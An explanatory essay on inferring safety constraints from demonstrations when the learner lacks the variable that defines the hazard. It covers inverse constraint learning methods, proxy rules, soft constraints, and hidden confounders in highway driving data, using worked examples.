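# Learning safety constraints from demonstrations when the learner cannot observe the hazard

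## Learning a prohibition without seeing its reason

Suppose a cleaner has just mopped a strip of floor in a station hall. Travellers who saw the mop or notice the shine walk around the strip. Someone watching from a distant balcony cannot see the mop or the shine, only people taking a longer route to the platforms than they need to. The watcher can reasonably conclude that people should keep off that part of the floor, but cannot know that the reason is water, so that the strip will be harmless in half an hour and a different strip may be slippery tomorrow.

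Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to extract safety rules from recordings of careful drivers, doctors or robot operators, because a recording rarely captures everything the careful person noticed. Anthropologists face it with customs that people keep up without being able to explain their purpose. In all these settings, a demonstrator (a person or agent) acts, and a learner (a person or program) watches and later has to act safely alone. The demonstrator either can perceive the hazard or follows a rule that guards against it.

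### Rewards, policies and constraints

Most of the technical literature describes a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability that taking an action in a state leads to each possible next state, and a reward, which is a number for each action in each state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. For the travellers, the state is where they are and what the floor is like, and the reward is higher the sooner they reach the platform.

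A constraint is a condition that an agent's behaviour must satisfy, however much reward the agent gives up to do so. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) represent a constraint with a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a budget α. The agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below α. If α is zero, the constraint is hard, and the agent may never take an action that carries a cost. If α is above zero, the constraint is soft, and the agent may sometimes incur a cost, even a large one, as long as the average total cost stays within the budget.

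A penalty subtracted from the reward differs from a constraint, although both can produce the same behaviour in the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an example with two routes in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The shorter route earns 10 and passes through a certain state, the longer one earns 9 and avoids it, and the expert always takes the longer one. One learner might conclude that the state is off limits, and another that entering it carries a penalty slightly above 1, say 1.1. In a new setting where the longer route earns only 8.8, the learner with the constraint still takes it, but the learner with the penalty takes the shorter route because 10 − 1.1 = 8.9, which is more than 8.8.

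A learner's feature space is the set of variables it uses to describe situations, so it can state rules only in those variables. The watcher on the balcony has variables for position and direction of travel but none for wetness.

### What inverse constraint learning takes in and returns

Inverse constraint learning infers, from demonstrations, the constraints that the demonstrator obeyed. The learner usually also receives the demonstrator's reward and a nominal model, a model of the task without the unknown constraint. It returns a constraint, typically a function that marks some combinations of state and action as forbidden. An agent that pursues the reward within those limits should behave as the demonstrator did. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that should not break the plates,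 whatever job it is doing in the kitchen. People rarely think to write such a rule down, but their behaviour conforms to it.

A learner can infer a prohibition from the reward that a demonstrator passed up. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason that if the demonstrator acts optimally, every higher-reward way of doing the same task must break some rule, since otherwise the demonstrator would have used it. The learner therefore needs to know the reward, because if it thought the demonstrator enjoyed walking, it could infer nothing from a detour. In a grid of 25 squares, any of which might be forbidden, there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, about 34 million. Four demonstrations narrow these to 256 if the learner uses them only to identify safe squares. Considering the higher-reward paths that the demonstrator did not take narrows them to three,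 and no further task could distinguish those three if the demonstrator minimizes path length. Chou and colleagues also show that a learner can prove only the outer shell of a forbidden region unsafe, to a depth of one time step's movement.

Inferring a prohibition from demonstrations is unreliable even when the learner can see everything the demonstrator sees. Kim and colleagues point out that earlier methods often forbid whatever the expert did not do. When they trained a constraint on demonstrations of a single maze task, the learned constraint included walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of their ten tasks. With demonstrations of all ten, they approximately recovered the real walls.

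Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that, under idealised conditions, the learner recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is larger than the set in which failure has already happened. A driver who avoids trees also avoids every combination of position and speed from which the car can no longer miss a tree, and a learner that sees only safe driving cannot tell which of the two the rule prohibits. Those combinations depend on the car's brakes and steering, so a rule learned from one vehicle does not necessarily apply to another.

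### The part of the state that the learner lacks

In all of these methods, the learner searches for a forbidden region in a space that contains it. When the hazard is hidden, the learner's space lacks a dimension needed to define that region.

The full state is (x, h), where the demonstrator observes both parts and the learner observes only x. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) splits the state in the same way, into a recorded and an unrecorded part. In the station, x is a traveller's position and h is whether the strip is wet. The true constraint is a function c*(x, h, a). The learner must infer a function ĉ(x, a), which gives the same output for stepping onto the strip whether the strip is wet or dry. More demonstrations of the same kind or a bigger neural network wouldn't help, because h is never among the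 inputs.

In Chou and colleagues' set-up, the designer supplies a feature function beforehand, and the learned unsafe set is a region of the space that function maps into. Later methods relax many other assumptions. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) requires neither a known model of the dynamics nor any unsafe data. Its method learns the dynamics near the safe demonstrations, uses them to generate behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour as evidence of what the expert had ruled out. The learned constraint is still a function of the recorded state and action.

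A learner can extend x to include past states and actions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use a policy that depends on the whole recorded history, from which the learner may be able to infer something about h. This helps only if the history contains information about h.

Wetness is also a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the demonstrator's actions and their outcomes. Travellers cross the strip only when it is dry, so a record of their crossings contains no falls, and a learner who takes it at face value will conclude that crossing is harmless. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such confounders are generally present when the expert observed something the imitator cannot. Yet Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) observe in *Causal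 Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that the popular imitation methods assume the record contains every variable the expert used.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, measured how much of a hazard an observation reveals, using a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C, and a colour camera shows temperature poorly. Their score is the share of the uncertainty about "safe or unsafe" that an observation removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The colour camera scored 0.22 and an infrared camera 0.80. Accuracy would have hidden much of that difference, because a classifier using the colour images still got 87% of cases right. In 20 trials, a safety controller with both cameras always lifted the pan in time, and one with the colour camera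 alone failed 85% of the time.

That robot failed even though it had an easier task than the watcher on the balcony, since its training data labeled each moment as safe or unsafe. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy distinguish a "known unknown", a quantity that the system represents but cannot measure well, from an "unknown unknown", which the system's learned description of the world may not include at all. A robot needs a variable for temperature before it can represent uncertainty about the temperature.

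### A proxy, a diluted rule, or silence

For a learner who has only avoidance to go on, the result depends on how x and h went together in the demonstrations.

Suppose that x determined h throughout the demonstrations, so that h = g(x) for some function g. Then c*(x, g(x), a) is a rule about x alone, and it fits every demonstration. Anwar and colleagues illustrate their method with a cartoon of such a case, in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion occupies the lower one. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge, but the learner's simulator has no lion in it. The learner notices that the expert gave up reward and infers that "(for some unknown reason)" it should avoid the lower bridge. Anwar and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one as long as the lion stays where it is. "Lower bridge" is a proxy, an observed variable that stands in for the hidden hazard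 because the two occurred together. If the lion moves to the upper bridge, the learner will still avoid the lower bridge, which is now safe, and walk into the lion. The learner could not have discovered this problem from the demonstrations, because "avoid the lower bridge" and "avoid the lion" agree on all of them.

If h varied while x stayed the same, the same x can lead to different actions, and no policy that depends only on x can match both. Benac and colleagues imagine a hospital whose records omit blood pressure, where doctors give Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest. A standard method for inferring rewards would conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. The data are equally consistent with the doctors being right every time and the records being incomplete. The choice between these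 explanations depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

A learner that cannot observe the hazard may reject a prohibition or follow it at the wrong times. Say the station floor is wet one day in four, and travellers cross the strip freely when it is dry but never when it is wet. A learner that takes all the demonstrations to be safe must reject a hard rule against crossing, because travellers cross on three days out of four. A learner that copies frequencies instead will detour on a quarter of days, picked without regard to the water. It will therefore cross a wet floor on three quarters of the wet days, or about 19% of all days. The inconsistent data are at least a sign that something may be missing, which a perfect proxy would not provide.

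The demonstrators may also never have had reason to go near the hazard. If nobody's route leads over the wet strip, nobody detours around it. Chou and colleagues note that when demonstrators minimize path length, a straight stretch of path has no shorter alternative and so provides no evidence of a constraint. And if two constraints differ only in states that the expert never visits, Kim and colleagues see no clear way to choose between them. The result then depends on the learner's default. A learner that looks for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour leaves the strip open, while one that treats everything unseen as unsafe closes the strip and most of the hall, and will be of little use for any new errand.

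When demonstrations reveal nothing about a constraint, the usual remedy is to collect more varied ones, as in the maze. This works in the maze because the walls have positions, which the learner observes as part of x. When the hazard is in h, which the learner cannot observe, sending demonstrators closer to it gives the learner behavior to explain, but the learner will still infer a proxy or a diluted rule.

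### Hazards nobody sees, and variables with the wrong weight

A hazard that neither party can perceive poses a different problem. If the travellers can't see the water either, they walk through it and some of them fall, and there is no avoidance to learn from. Shao and colleagues separate the two cases with an example from airline pricing. The experts who set profit margins know about seasonal patterns and events that the dataset omits. Fluctuating operating costs also move the final price, but the experts do not know these when they set the margin. Both are missing from the learner's data. Only the seasonal knowledge shapes the experts' decisions, though, and the costs add noise that the learner ought to strip out. (People may of course avoid a danger they cannot perceive because they have inherited a rule against it, as with some food taboos. Their behaviour then does carry information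 about the danger.)

A learner can also misinterpret variables it does observe. Shao and colleagues describe work on "causal confusion", in which the learner relies on a recorded feature that correlates with the expert's actions but does not cause them. Suppose a watcher can see the shine on the floor but attributes the detours to a yellow trolley parked beside it. A day with a trolley and no water would correct the mistake, because the right explanation, the shine, was already in x. The watcher on the balcony, who cannot see the shine, would learn from the same day that the trolley was the wrong explanation but would have no other explanation to replace it.

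### Why a prohibition is harder to learn than a procedure

A practice is causally opaque when the person copying it cannot trace its effect to the steps that produce it. *Religion and Morality* treats this as a hallmark of ritual. *Opaque Social Instruments* notes that people reproduce opaque procedures faithfully even when no one can explain them. Copying is easier because the steps are visible. The learner can reproduce all of them and sort them out later, and a useless step usually adds only a little effort. *Social Learning in the Real-World* discusses a theory of children's imitation called "copy-all, refine later".

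Avoiding something involves no distinct action that an onlooker can observe. Travellers who keep off the wet strip are also not singing, not sitting down and not using the far staircase. To pick out the omission that matters, an onlooker needs some idea of what they would otherwise have done. In inverse constraint learning, the learner gets this from the reward and the nominal model. If either is wrong, the learner will infer prohibitions that don't exist or miss real ones.

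Refining the rule afterwards is also difficult, because testing whether a prohibition is unnecessary requires someone to do the forbidden thing. A cook can usually test a recipe step safely by leaving it out, though this is just as risky if the step removes a poison. When the hazard is hidden, even a harmless result proves little, because the hazard may have been absent that day, for example because the floor was dry.

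Speech solves part of the problem, because a warning such as "keep off" gives the learner something to observe where a demonstration would show only the absence of an act. But *Norms emerge through iterated learning* proposes that teachers tend to shorten their advice to "Don't do A", and that learners may then take A to be forbidden when the teacher only meant that it was unwise. A learner who hears only the short version knows which act to avoid but cannot tell when it would be safe.

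## People walking around an obstacle missing from the learner's map

An early experiment in inverse constraint learning closely resembles the station hall. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room to a fixed goal, with an obstacle on the floor in between. The learner's map of the room omitted the obstacle and divided the floor into cells one foot square. The learner received only the cell each walker was in at each moment. It inferred from the detours that a group of cells in the middle of the room, where the obstacle lay, was forbidden.

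The obstacle was probably spilt coffee. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes 16 people who walked to a goal across an empty floor and then around a coffee spill, and Scobee and Sastry thank four members of that team for sharing their data. The team wanted a drone to keep clear of the walkers. When people left the straight line, the drone only became less confident in its predictions and did not try to locate the spill.

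Scobee and Sastry could fit a distance-based reward to walks through the same space without the obstacle, which gave them unusually good evidence of what people would have done had it not been there. Most applications have to assume a reward instead.

The learner missed some of the obstacle's cells, but it marked enough of them that a walker who avoided the marked cells would be unlikely to enter the rest. It also marked three empty cells. A more sensitive setting would have found more of the obstacle, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have produced more false alarms.

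The learned rule consists only of positions, so it works only while the obstacle stays where it is. The learner will keep walking around the old spot after someone mops up the coffee, and it will walk through a new spill two metres away. Scobee and Sastry present this use of their method as a way to detect what has changed in a familiar space, and a list of cells works well for that purpose. The learner could also keep its list current by watching new walks, but it would then be safe only where people who can see the floor had already walked.

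### How the method chooses a constraint

The method is called maximum likelihood constraint inference. It looks for the constraint that would make the observed behaviour most probable, and it starts from a model of how people choose routes. The probability of a route ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where R(ξ) is the total reward along the route and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A route that earns one unit more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. People in this model usually choose well but sometimes take a poor route.

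A constraint reduces the probability of some routes to zero and makes the rest more likely. If the removed routes had a total probability of q, each remaining route becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely as before, and a set of N demonstrations that use only remaining routes becomes (1/(1 − q))ᴺ times as likely. If even one demonstration used a removed route, the probability of the whole set drops to zero. So if all constraints were equally plausible beforehand, the best one removes the routes with the highest total probability without excluding any demonstration.

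If any rule were allowed, the learner would always choose one that forbids everything nobody did. Scobee and Sastry therefore limit it to simple rules, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature, such as a type of surface. The learner picks the best simple rule, adds it to its model, recalculates the route probabilities and picks again. This greedy procedure can miss the best combination of rules, but Scobee and Sastry prove that it always excludes at least about 63% of the probability that the best combination of the same number of rules would exclude.

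The learner stops adding rules when another rule would bring its predictions only slightly closer to the observed mix of routes. Scobee and Sastry measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They prefer it to the probability of the demonstrations because that depends on how many demonstrations there are. A rule that excludes a share q of the remaining probability reduces the divergence by ln(1/(1 − q)). Their threshold was 0.1, so the learner adds a rule only if it excludes at least 9.5% of the remaining probability.

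That figure helps explain both kinds of mistake. If the model gives each walker a 10% chance of crossing some harmless cell, all 16 will miss it by luck about 19% of the time, and the learner may then forbid it. The learner can also miss a real prohibition if hardly anyone would have wanted to break it. Scobee and Sastry tested the method in a simulated grid where the goal lay to the right of the start along the bottom edge, and one of the true constraints forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The learner found other constraints from 100 demonstrations but missed this one, because nobody heading for that goal had any reason to make the move.

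### A red mat on a wet floor

Suppose three routes lead to the platforms. The learner's nominal model, fitted when the whole floor was dry, gives route A a probability of 0.6, route B 0.3 and route C 0.1. Route A now crosses a red mat in cell 7, where the floor is always wet. The learner has variables for mats and cells but none for water. Ten demonstrators see the water and avoid route A. Eight take B and two take C.

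"Avoid red mats" and "avoid cell 7" each exclude only route A. Under either rule, the probability of B rises from 0.3 to 0.75 and that of C from 0.1 to 0.25. Each demonstration becomes 2.5 times as likely, and all ten together become 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, times as likely. This is strong evidence that something keeps people off route A, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the mat or the cell. More demonstrations like these would support both rules equally.

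The learner's output would not show the tie. Suppose the learner happens to pick "avoid red mats". That rule already excludes route A, so adding "avoid cell 7" would bring no improvement, and the procedure stops. An engineer reading the result would see only one well-supported rule about mats.

The choice matters once mats no longer reliably indicate water. Suppose that later only 30% of the wet patches on route A have a mat. A learner that avoids mats will treat route A as open in the other 70% of wet episodes and take it with probability 0.6, so it will cross a wet floor in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of wet episodes.

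A learner that avoids cell 7 never uses route A, so it stays dry in all of these episodes, but it also takes a detour on dry days. If the water moves to route B, the outdated rule makes the learner two and a half times as likely to walk through it, because avoiding A raises the share of trips on B from 30% to 75%.

### When the floor is only sometimes wet

In the example so far, the learner could express a rule that fitted the demonstrations perfectly, because the mat, the cell and the water always occurred together. Now suppose that the mat is always in cell 7 but the floor under it is only sometimes wet, and only the demonstrators can see whether it is. Nine of the ten demonstrators detour along B or C. The tenth arrives when the floor is dry and walks straight across.

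A single crossing rules out both "avoid red mats" and "avoid cell 7", since either constraint would make that demonstration impossible. The nine detours then have no effect, and the learner falls back on its nominal model, taking route A 60% of the time whether the floor is wet or dry.

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs every demonstration to respect the constraint, and they suggest relaxing this for data in which people occasionally break the rules. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) does so by replacing the ban with a penalty in proportion to the seriousness of the violation, as did the earlier *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021). In the station, a penalty w on crossing the mat multiplies the weight of route A by exp(−w). The penalty that fits best is the one that brings the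 probability of A down to the observed one in ten:

0.6 exp(−w) / (0.6 exp(−w) + 0.4) = 0.1,

which gives exp(w) = 13.5 and w = ln 13.5, or about 2.6. With this penalty, the ten demonstrations are about 250 times as likely as under the nominal model.

The fit is good, but the learner now crosses the mat 10% of the time whether the floor is wet or dry. The demonstrators never crossed when the floor was wet. If they followed the nominal model when it was dry, they crossed 60% of the time, so their overall rate of 10% means the floor was dry about one time in six. The learner matches their average rate, but it skips most of the safe crossings and makes some dangerous ones.

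A budget has the same problem. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) infers soft constraints, defined above as limits on the average total cost. If each crossing of the mat has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.1 allows an average of one crossing in every ten trips. A learner can stay within that budget even if it makes all its crossings on a wet floor, because a crossing has the same cost whether the floor is wet or dry.

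In *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, Gaurav (2025) defends soft constraints partly because they allow for sensor noise and measurement error. This is reasonable when the exceptions in the data are noise. If a tired commuter sometimes walks across a wet mat by mistake, or a tracking camera sometimes puts a walker in the wrong cell, one crossing should not outweigh nine detours. But the tenth demonstrator made no mistake, and the camera recorded the crossing correctly. Treating that crossing as an error discards the only sign in the data that the danger comes and goes.

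### Would more varied demonstrations help?

One could reply that the ten demonstrators worked in conditions that were too similar. They all faced the same mat in the same cell, and a sensible engineer would also collect data from other mats, cells and errands.

This would settle the original tie. If staff move the mat to a dry cell on route B while cell 7 stays wet, people will walk over the mat and still avoid cell 7, which rules out "avoid red mats" and leaves "avoid cell 7". If staff had instead moved the mat to another wet patch and let cell 7 dry out, the demonstrations would have favoured "avoid red mats". But if the recordings run long enough to include the mats and cell 7 in both wet and dry conditions, people will at some point have crossed a dry mat and a dry cell 7, so both rules fail. The combined rule "avoid a red mat in cell 7" also fails once someone crosses there on a dry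 day, which leaves the learner with none of its candidates.

The best-known evidence that varied demonstrations help comes from a maze experiment by Kim and colleagues. On a grid of 100 squares, their learner marked 15 open squares as walls when trained on only one task, and none when trained on all ten. Their method has two parts that work against each other. One looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows on each task, and the other adjusts the constraint to penalise whatever this behaviour does that the experts did not. All the tasks share a single constraint, so it cannot forbid something just because one expert did not do it.

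Kim and colleagues also work out how varied the demonstrations must be. To determine a constraint completely, the learner must see as many expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. No policy can be a mixture of the others, and each must give up some reward because of the constraint. For a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, that means 400 expert policies. They call this condition too strong to be practical, and show that far fewer tasks can be enough for the learner to do well on average on new tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

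Both guarantees assume that the true constraint is one of the candidates and is the same in every task. These assumptions hold in the maze. In two simpler tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to obey a limit on its speed or its position. Kim and colleagues gave the learned constraint only the relevant variable as input, and it converged to the correct limit. In the station, the true constraint concerns water. It changes from day to day when expressed in terms of mats and cells, so neither guarantee applies, however many errands the learner watches.

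A detour can also reflect the demonstrator's taste, which varies from person to person. People who enjoy walking on grass will avoid bare ground even when it is safe. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, built on Scobee and Sastry's approach to separate preferences from hazards. They simulated 20 walks across a small grid, half by a walker who likes grass and half by one who likes rocks, and did not tell the learner which walk was whose. The learner sorted the walks by preference, then looked for tiles that, if forbidden, would make both groups' walks more likely. It found the water tiles, which neither walker could enter, but it also forbade some harmless tiles that neither had visited.

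If some travellers in the station disliked red mats, it would help the learner to observe people with different tastes. It would see that people who are indifferent to mats also avoid this one, so the reason is probably shared. The learner would be right to infer a constraint, but it would still have to express it as a rule about mats or cells.

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) reports how quickly extra demonstrations help. In one test with a pair of mobile robot arms, the share of entries on which the inferred and true descriptions of the constraints disagreed fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. Watching both robots also worked better than watching only the one subject to the constraints, because the two were physically coupled and the other robot's response revealed something about its partner's limits. Unlike more repetitions, watching the second robot gives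 the learner a new source of observations. In the station, the equivalent might be to record how people place their feet as well as where they walk, if they tread more carefully near water.

### Asking for the right demonstration

A learner can request varied demonstrations instead of relying on chance to provide them. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. It draws several plausible versions of the constraint from this model and looks for the point on each version's boundary where the estimate is least certain. It then chooses a start and a goal such that the shortest safe path between them would probably touch the boundary at that point, asks for a demonstration, and updates the model.

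In simulations of a wheeled vehicle with three differently shaped obstacles, Qiu and colleagues' method correctly classified 99.6% to 100% of sampled points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when the learner chose starts and goals at random. For a simulated quadcopter with an hourglass-shaped constraint, the method classified 99.2% correctly, compared with 94.2% for random choices. Most of the improvement on the wheeled vehicle came near the edges of the obstacles, where random demonstrations had left gaps.

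The learner's uncertainty, however, is about coordinates it already has, either positions in space or the joint angles of a robot arm. In the station, it could request a demonstration of somebody walking between two points on either side of cell 7. It could not specify a wet or dry floor, because it has no way to represent the difference. If all its requests happened to fall on wet days, it would become increasingly certain about cell 7 and have no reason to request another demonstration on a dry day.

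A learner should be able to find out where the floor is dangerous without anyone having to slip. Zhang and colleagues' method needs no unsafe data because it only simulates the more rewarding alternatives to the expert's behaviour. They prove that if the expert's behaviour is the best possible within the constraint, any stretch of behaviour that would have earned more reward overall must violate the constraint at some step. On five simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies spent 35% to 97% fewer steps in violation than those of the main earlier method for learning from fixed datasets, even though that method also had 200,000 recorded steps of behaviour that might be unsafe.

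The proof remains correct when the hazard is hidden, provided it is applied to a single occasion. If a traveller detours around a wet mat, the more direct walk that the learner imagines across it would have broken the constraint that day. The learner goes wrong when it stores this as a fact about the mat. When another traveller walks straight across on a dry day, the training procedure receives the same position and movement as an example of permitted behaviour. It then raises the learned constraint value at that point because of the imagined crossing and lowers it because of the real one. Generating more imagined crossings cannot resolve the conflict, since none of them includes the state of the floor.

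### Choosing which variables matter

Perhaps the designers gave the learner too few variables. They could record every variable that might be relevant and let the learner find out which ones the constraint depends on, a problem called feature selection.

Letting the learned constraint use every available variable does not work well. Gaurav tested this on two simulated robots whose true constraint depended on a single position coordinate, and the learned constraint bore little resemblance to the true one. Gaurav attributes this to overfitting to accidental patterns in a limited set of demonstrations. The resulting behaviour was also further from the expert's on both robots, but those differences were within the margin of error, so the mismatch between the learned and true constraints is stronger evidence.

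Gaurav instead compares the expert with an agent that pursues the same reward but ignores the constraint. The method first picks the variable whose distribution differs most between the two. It then infers a constraint from that variable alone, trains a new agent to obey it, and checks which variables still differ. On the more complex robot, which had 121 variables, the correct one typically ranked sixth. This ranking is good enough to rule out most variables, but not to identify the cause of the expert's caution.

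Gaurav tested whether the procedure avoids redundant variables by adding an exact copy of one variable to a simple task in which a cart balances a pole. Ranking all the variables once typically put the original first and the copy second. When the learner inferred a new constraint after each choice, the copy typically dropped to fourth, because a constraint on the original had already accounted for the difference.

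This is the right way to treat an exact copy. But the first set of station demonstrations also gives the learner no way to distinguish "red mat" from "cell 7". The procedure would keep one and demote the other, and it might demote the one that still works after the mats move. The real reason for the detours is water, which the procedure cannot select because it is not on the list. Gaurav names partially observable settings, in which the learner sees only part of the state, among the field's open problems.

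If someone had put a moisture sensor under the floor, the same procedure could have picked out its readings even if nobody had suspected that water was the reason. This is a reason to record more variables than seem necessary, starting before the demonstrations begin. But each added variable is also another possible proxy, and a small set of demonstrations may not be enough to separate the effect of moisture from that of a mat that was always there when the floor was wet.

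## Highway driving recorded without brake lights

A moisture sensor can only help with future demonstrations. Researchers often use recordings that somebody else made for another purpose, so they are limited to the variables in those recordings. Many driving researchers use highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The drivers could see the brake lights of the car in front, but the data do not include brake lights.

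For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) flew a drone at six locations beside motorways near Cologne, filming about 420 metres of road each time. Their 16.5 hours of video cover 110,000 vehicles, half of which are in view for less than 14 seconds. A neural network detected the vehicles in each frame, and further processing produced smoothed positions, speeds and accelerations, with position errors of about 10 cm. The researchers preferred a drone to roadside cameras because drivers hardly notice it and so drive as usual, and because vehicles do not hide one another when filmed from above. The recordings therefore show more of the surrounding traffic than any driver sees, but they do not show brake lights, which drivers rely on.

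### A perfect copy that scores half as well

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim reduce this situation to five variables, each of which is either 0 or 1. Z stands for the recorded speeds and positions of the two cars, L for the front car's tail light, X for the following driver's choice of acceleration, and Y for how well that driver does, with 1 the better result. U stands for everything else that affects the light. The learner observes Z and X but not L, U or Y. Three equations connect them:

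L ← Z ⊕ U

X ← Z ⊕ ¬L

Y ← X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal, and ¬L is the opposite of L. Z and U are independent tosses of a fair coin.

Putting the second equation into the third gives Y = Z ⊕ ¬L ⊕ Z ⊕ L. The two Zs cancel, which leaves ¬L ⊕ L, and this is always 1. The demonstrator therefore gets the better result every time. The four possible cases, which are equally likely, work out as follows:

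| Z | U | L | Demonstrator's X | Demonstrator's Y | Learner's Y if it picks X = 0 | Learner's Y if it picks X = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For each value of Z, the demonstrator picks X = 1 in one case and X = 0 in the other. A policy that perfectly copies the recorded behaviour therefore picks each with probability 0.5. It is right half the time, so its average score is 0.5. No other policy based on Z does better, because each choice is right in one case and wrong in the other.

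Both actions occur with both values of Z, so a learner of hard constraints would find nothing forbidden, as with the mat on the sometimes wet floor.

The equations are an odd model of driving. If X = 1 means accelerating and L = 1 means a lit tail light, the demonstrator behaves sensibly when Z is 0, accelerating only if the light is off. But when Z is 1, the demonstrator accelerates only if the light is on. The equations are useful because they make Z completely uninformative about the light. On a real road, however, a braking car soon slows down, so the learner can infer what the light signalled from the car's recorded speed, though slightly later than if it had seen the light.

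The highD data may contain a trace of that warning. Krajewski and colleagues smoothed each vehicle's path using all its detections, including later ones, so the recorded acceleration at a given moment partly reflects what the car did next. A learner could come to rely on this hint, which would be unavailable on the road because the car's future positions are not yet known.

### When a missing variable matters

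A missing variable is sometimes harmless, and Zhang and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when. A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pavement that rain or a lawn sprinkler can make slippery. The season affects both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs. Someone who notices that the sprinkler has been running for a long time can therefore infer something about the season, and so about the rain, but not if they turned it on themselves, because the season then no longer controls the sprinkler. The diagram shows this intervention by removing the arrow from the season to the sprinkler.

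A learner that takes over from a demonstrator intervenes in the same way. In the brake-light example, arrows run from Z to L, X and Y, from L to X and Y, and from X to Y. When the learner starts driving, the arrow from L to X disappears, because the learner cannot see the brake light and so cannot respond to it.

Two variables can be associated through any path of arrows between them, whichever way the arrows point. Taking account of a variable in the middle of a path usually removes the association through that path. For instance, the sprinkler and the rain are associated through the season, but not within a single season. The opposite happens where two arrows on the path point to the same variable. Rain and the sprinkler both make the pavement slippery, but this path doesn't associate them until we take the slipperiness into account. If the pavement is slippery and the sprinkler was off,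 it probably rained.

Zhang and colleagues call their test the π-backdoor criterion, after the usual symbol for a policy. A set of variables is admissible if the learner can use all of them when choosing its action, and if they block every path between the action and the outcome once all arrows leaving the action are deleted. Deleting those arrows removes the action's own effects and leaves any association that arises because something else influenced both the demonstrator's choice and the outcome.

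Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner can match the demonstrator's results if and only if an admissible set exists. The learner then only has to choose each action as often as the demonstrator did for the same values of the variables in that set.

The brake-light example has no admissible set because the learner does not observe the light, L, the only variable that could block the path X ← L → Y.

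Suppose instead that the third equation is Y ← X ⊕ Z, so that the light still influences the driver but has no direct effect on the outcome. The remaining paths are X ← Z → Y and X ← L ← Z → Y. Both pass through Z, so Z alone is admissible. In the four cases in the table, the demonstrator now scores 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5, and a copy that tosses a coin also averages 0.5. The theorem is about matching the demonstrator's results, even if they are poor. The demonstrator reacts to an irrelevant light, and the learner can replace those reactions with random choices without lowering the average score.

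The recordings don't show which diagram is right, because they contain neither the light nor the outcome, so the designer has to decide from knowledge of driving. This is easy for braking on a motorway, since a lit tail light means the car ahead is slowing down and the distance to it will soon shrink. It is harder when nobody knows what the demonstrators were reacting to, because the designer then has to draw arrows for an unidentified variable.

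### More recorded variables can make imitation worse

Using every recorded variable can be a mistake for a learner. Zhang and colleagues show this with a modified version of the highD data that includes a third car, on the left. Its driver also reacts to the front car's tail light, and brakes in bad weather. The weather, which the learner does not observe, also affects the outcome. In this version the tail light has no direct effect on the outcome, so the front car's speed is an admissible set by itself.

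Adding the left car's braking to that set makes the set inadmissible. The left car brakes because of either the light or the weather, so two arrows meet at its braking, and taking it into account opens a path from the demonstrator's action to the outcome. The learner notices that the demonstrator tends to slow down when the left car does, and copies this. But the demonstrator was responding only to the light, and the learner now also responds to the weather, so its results differ from the demonstrator's.

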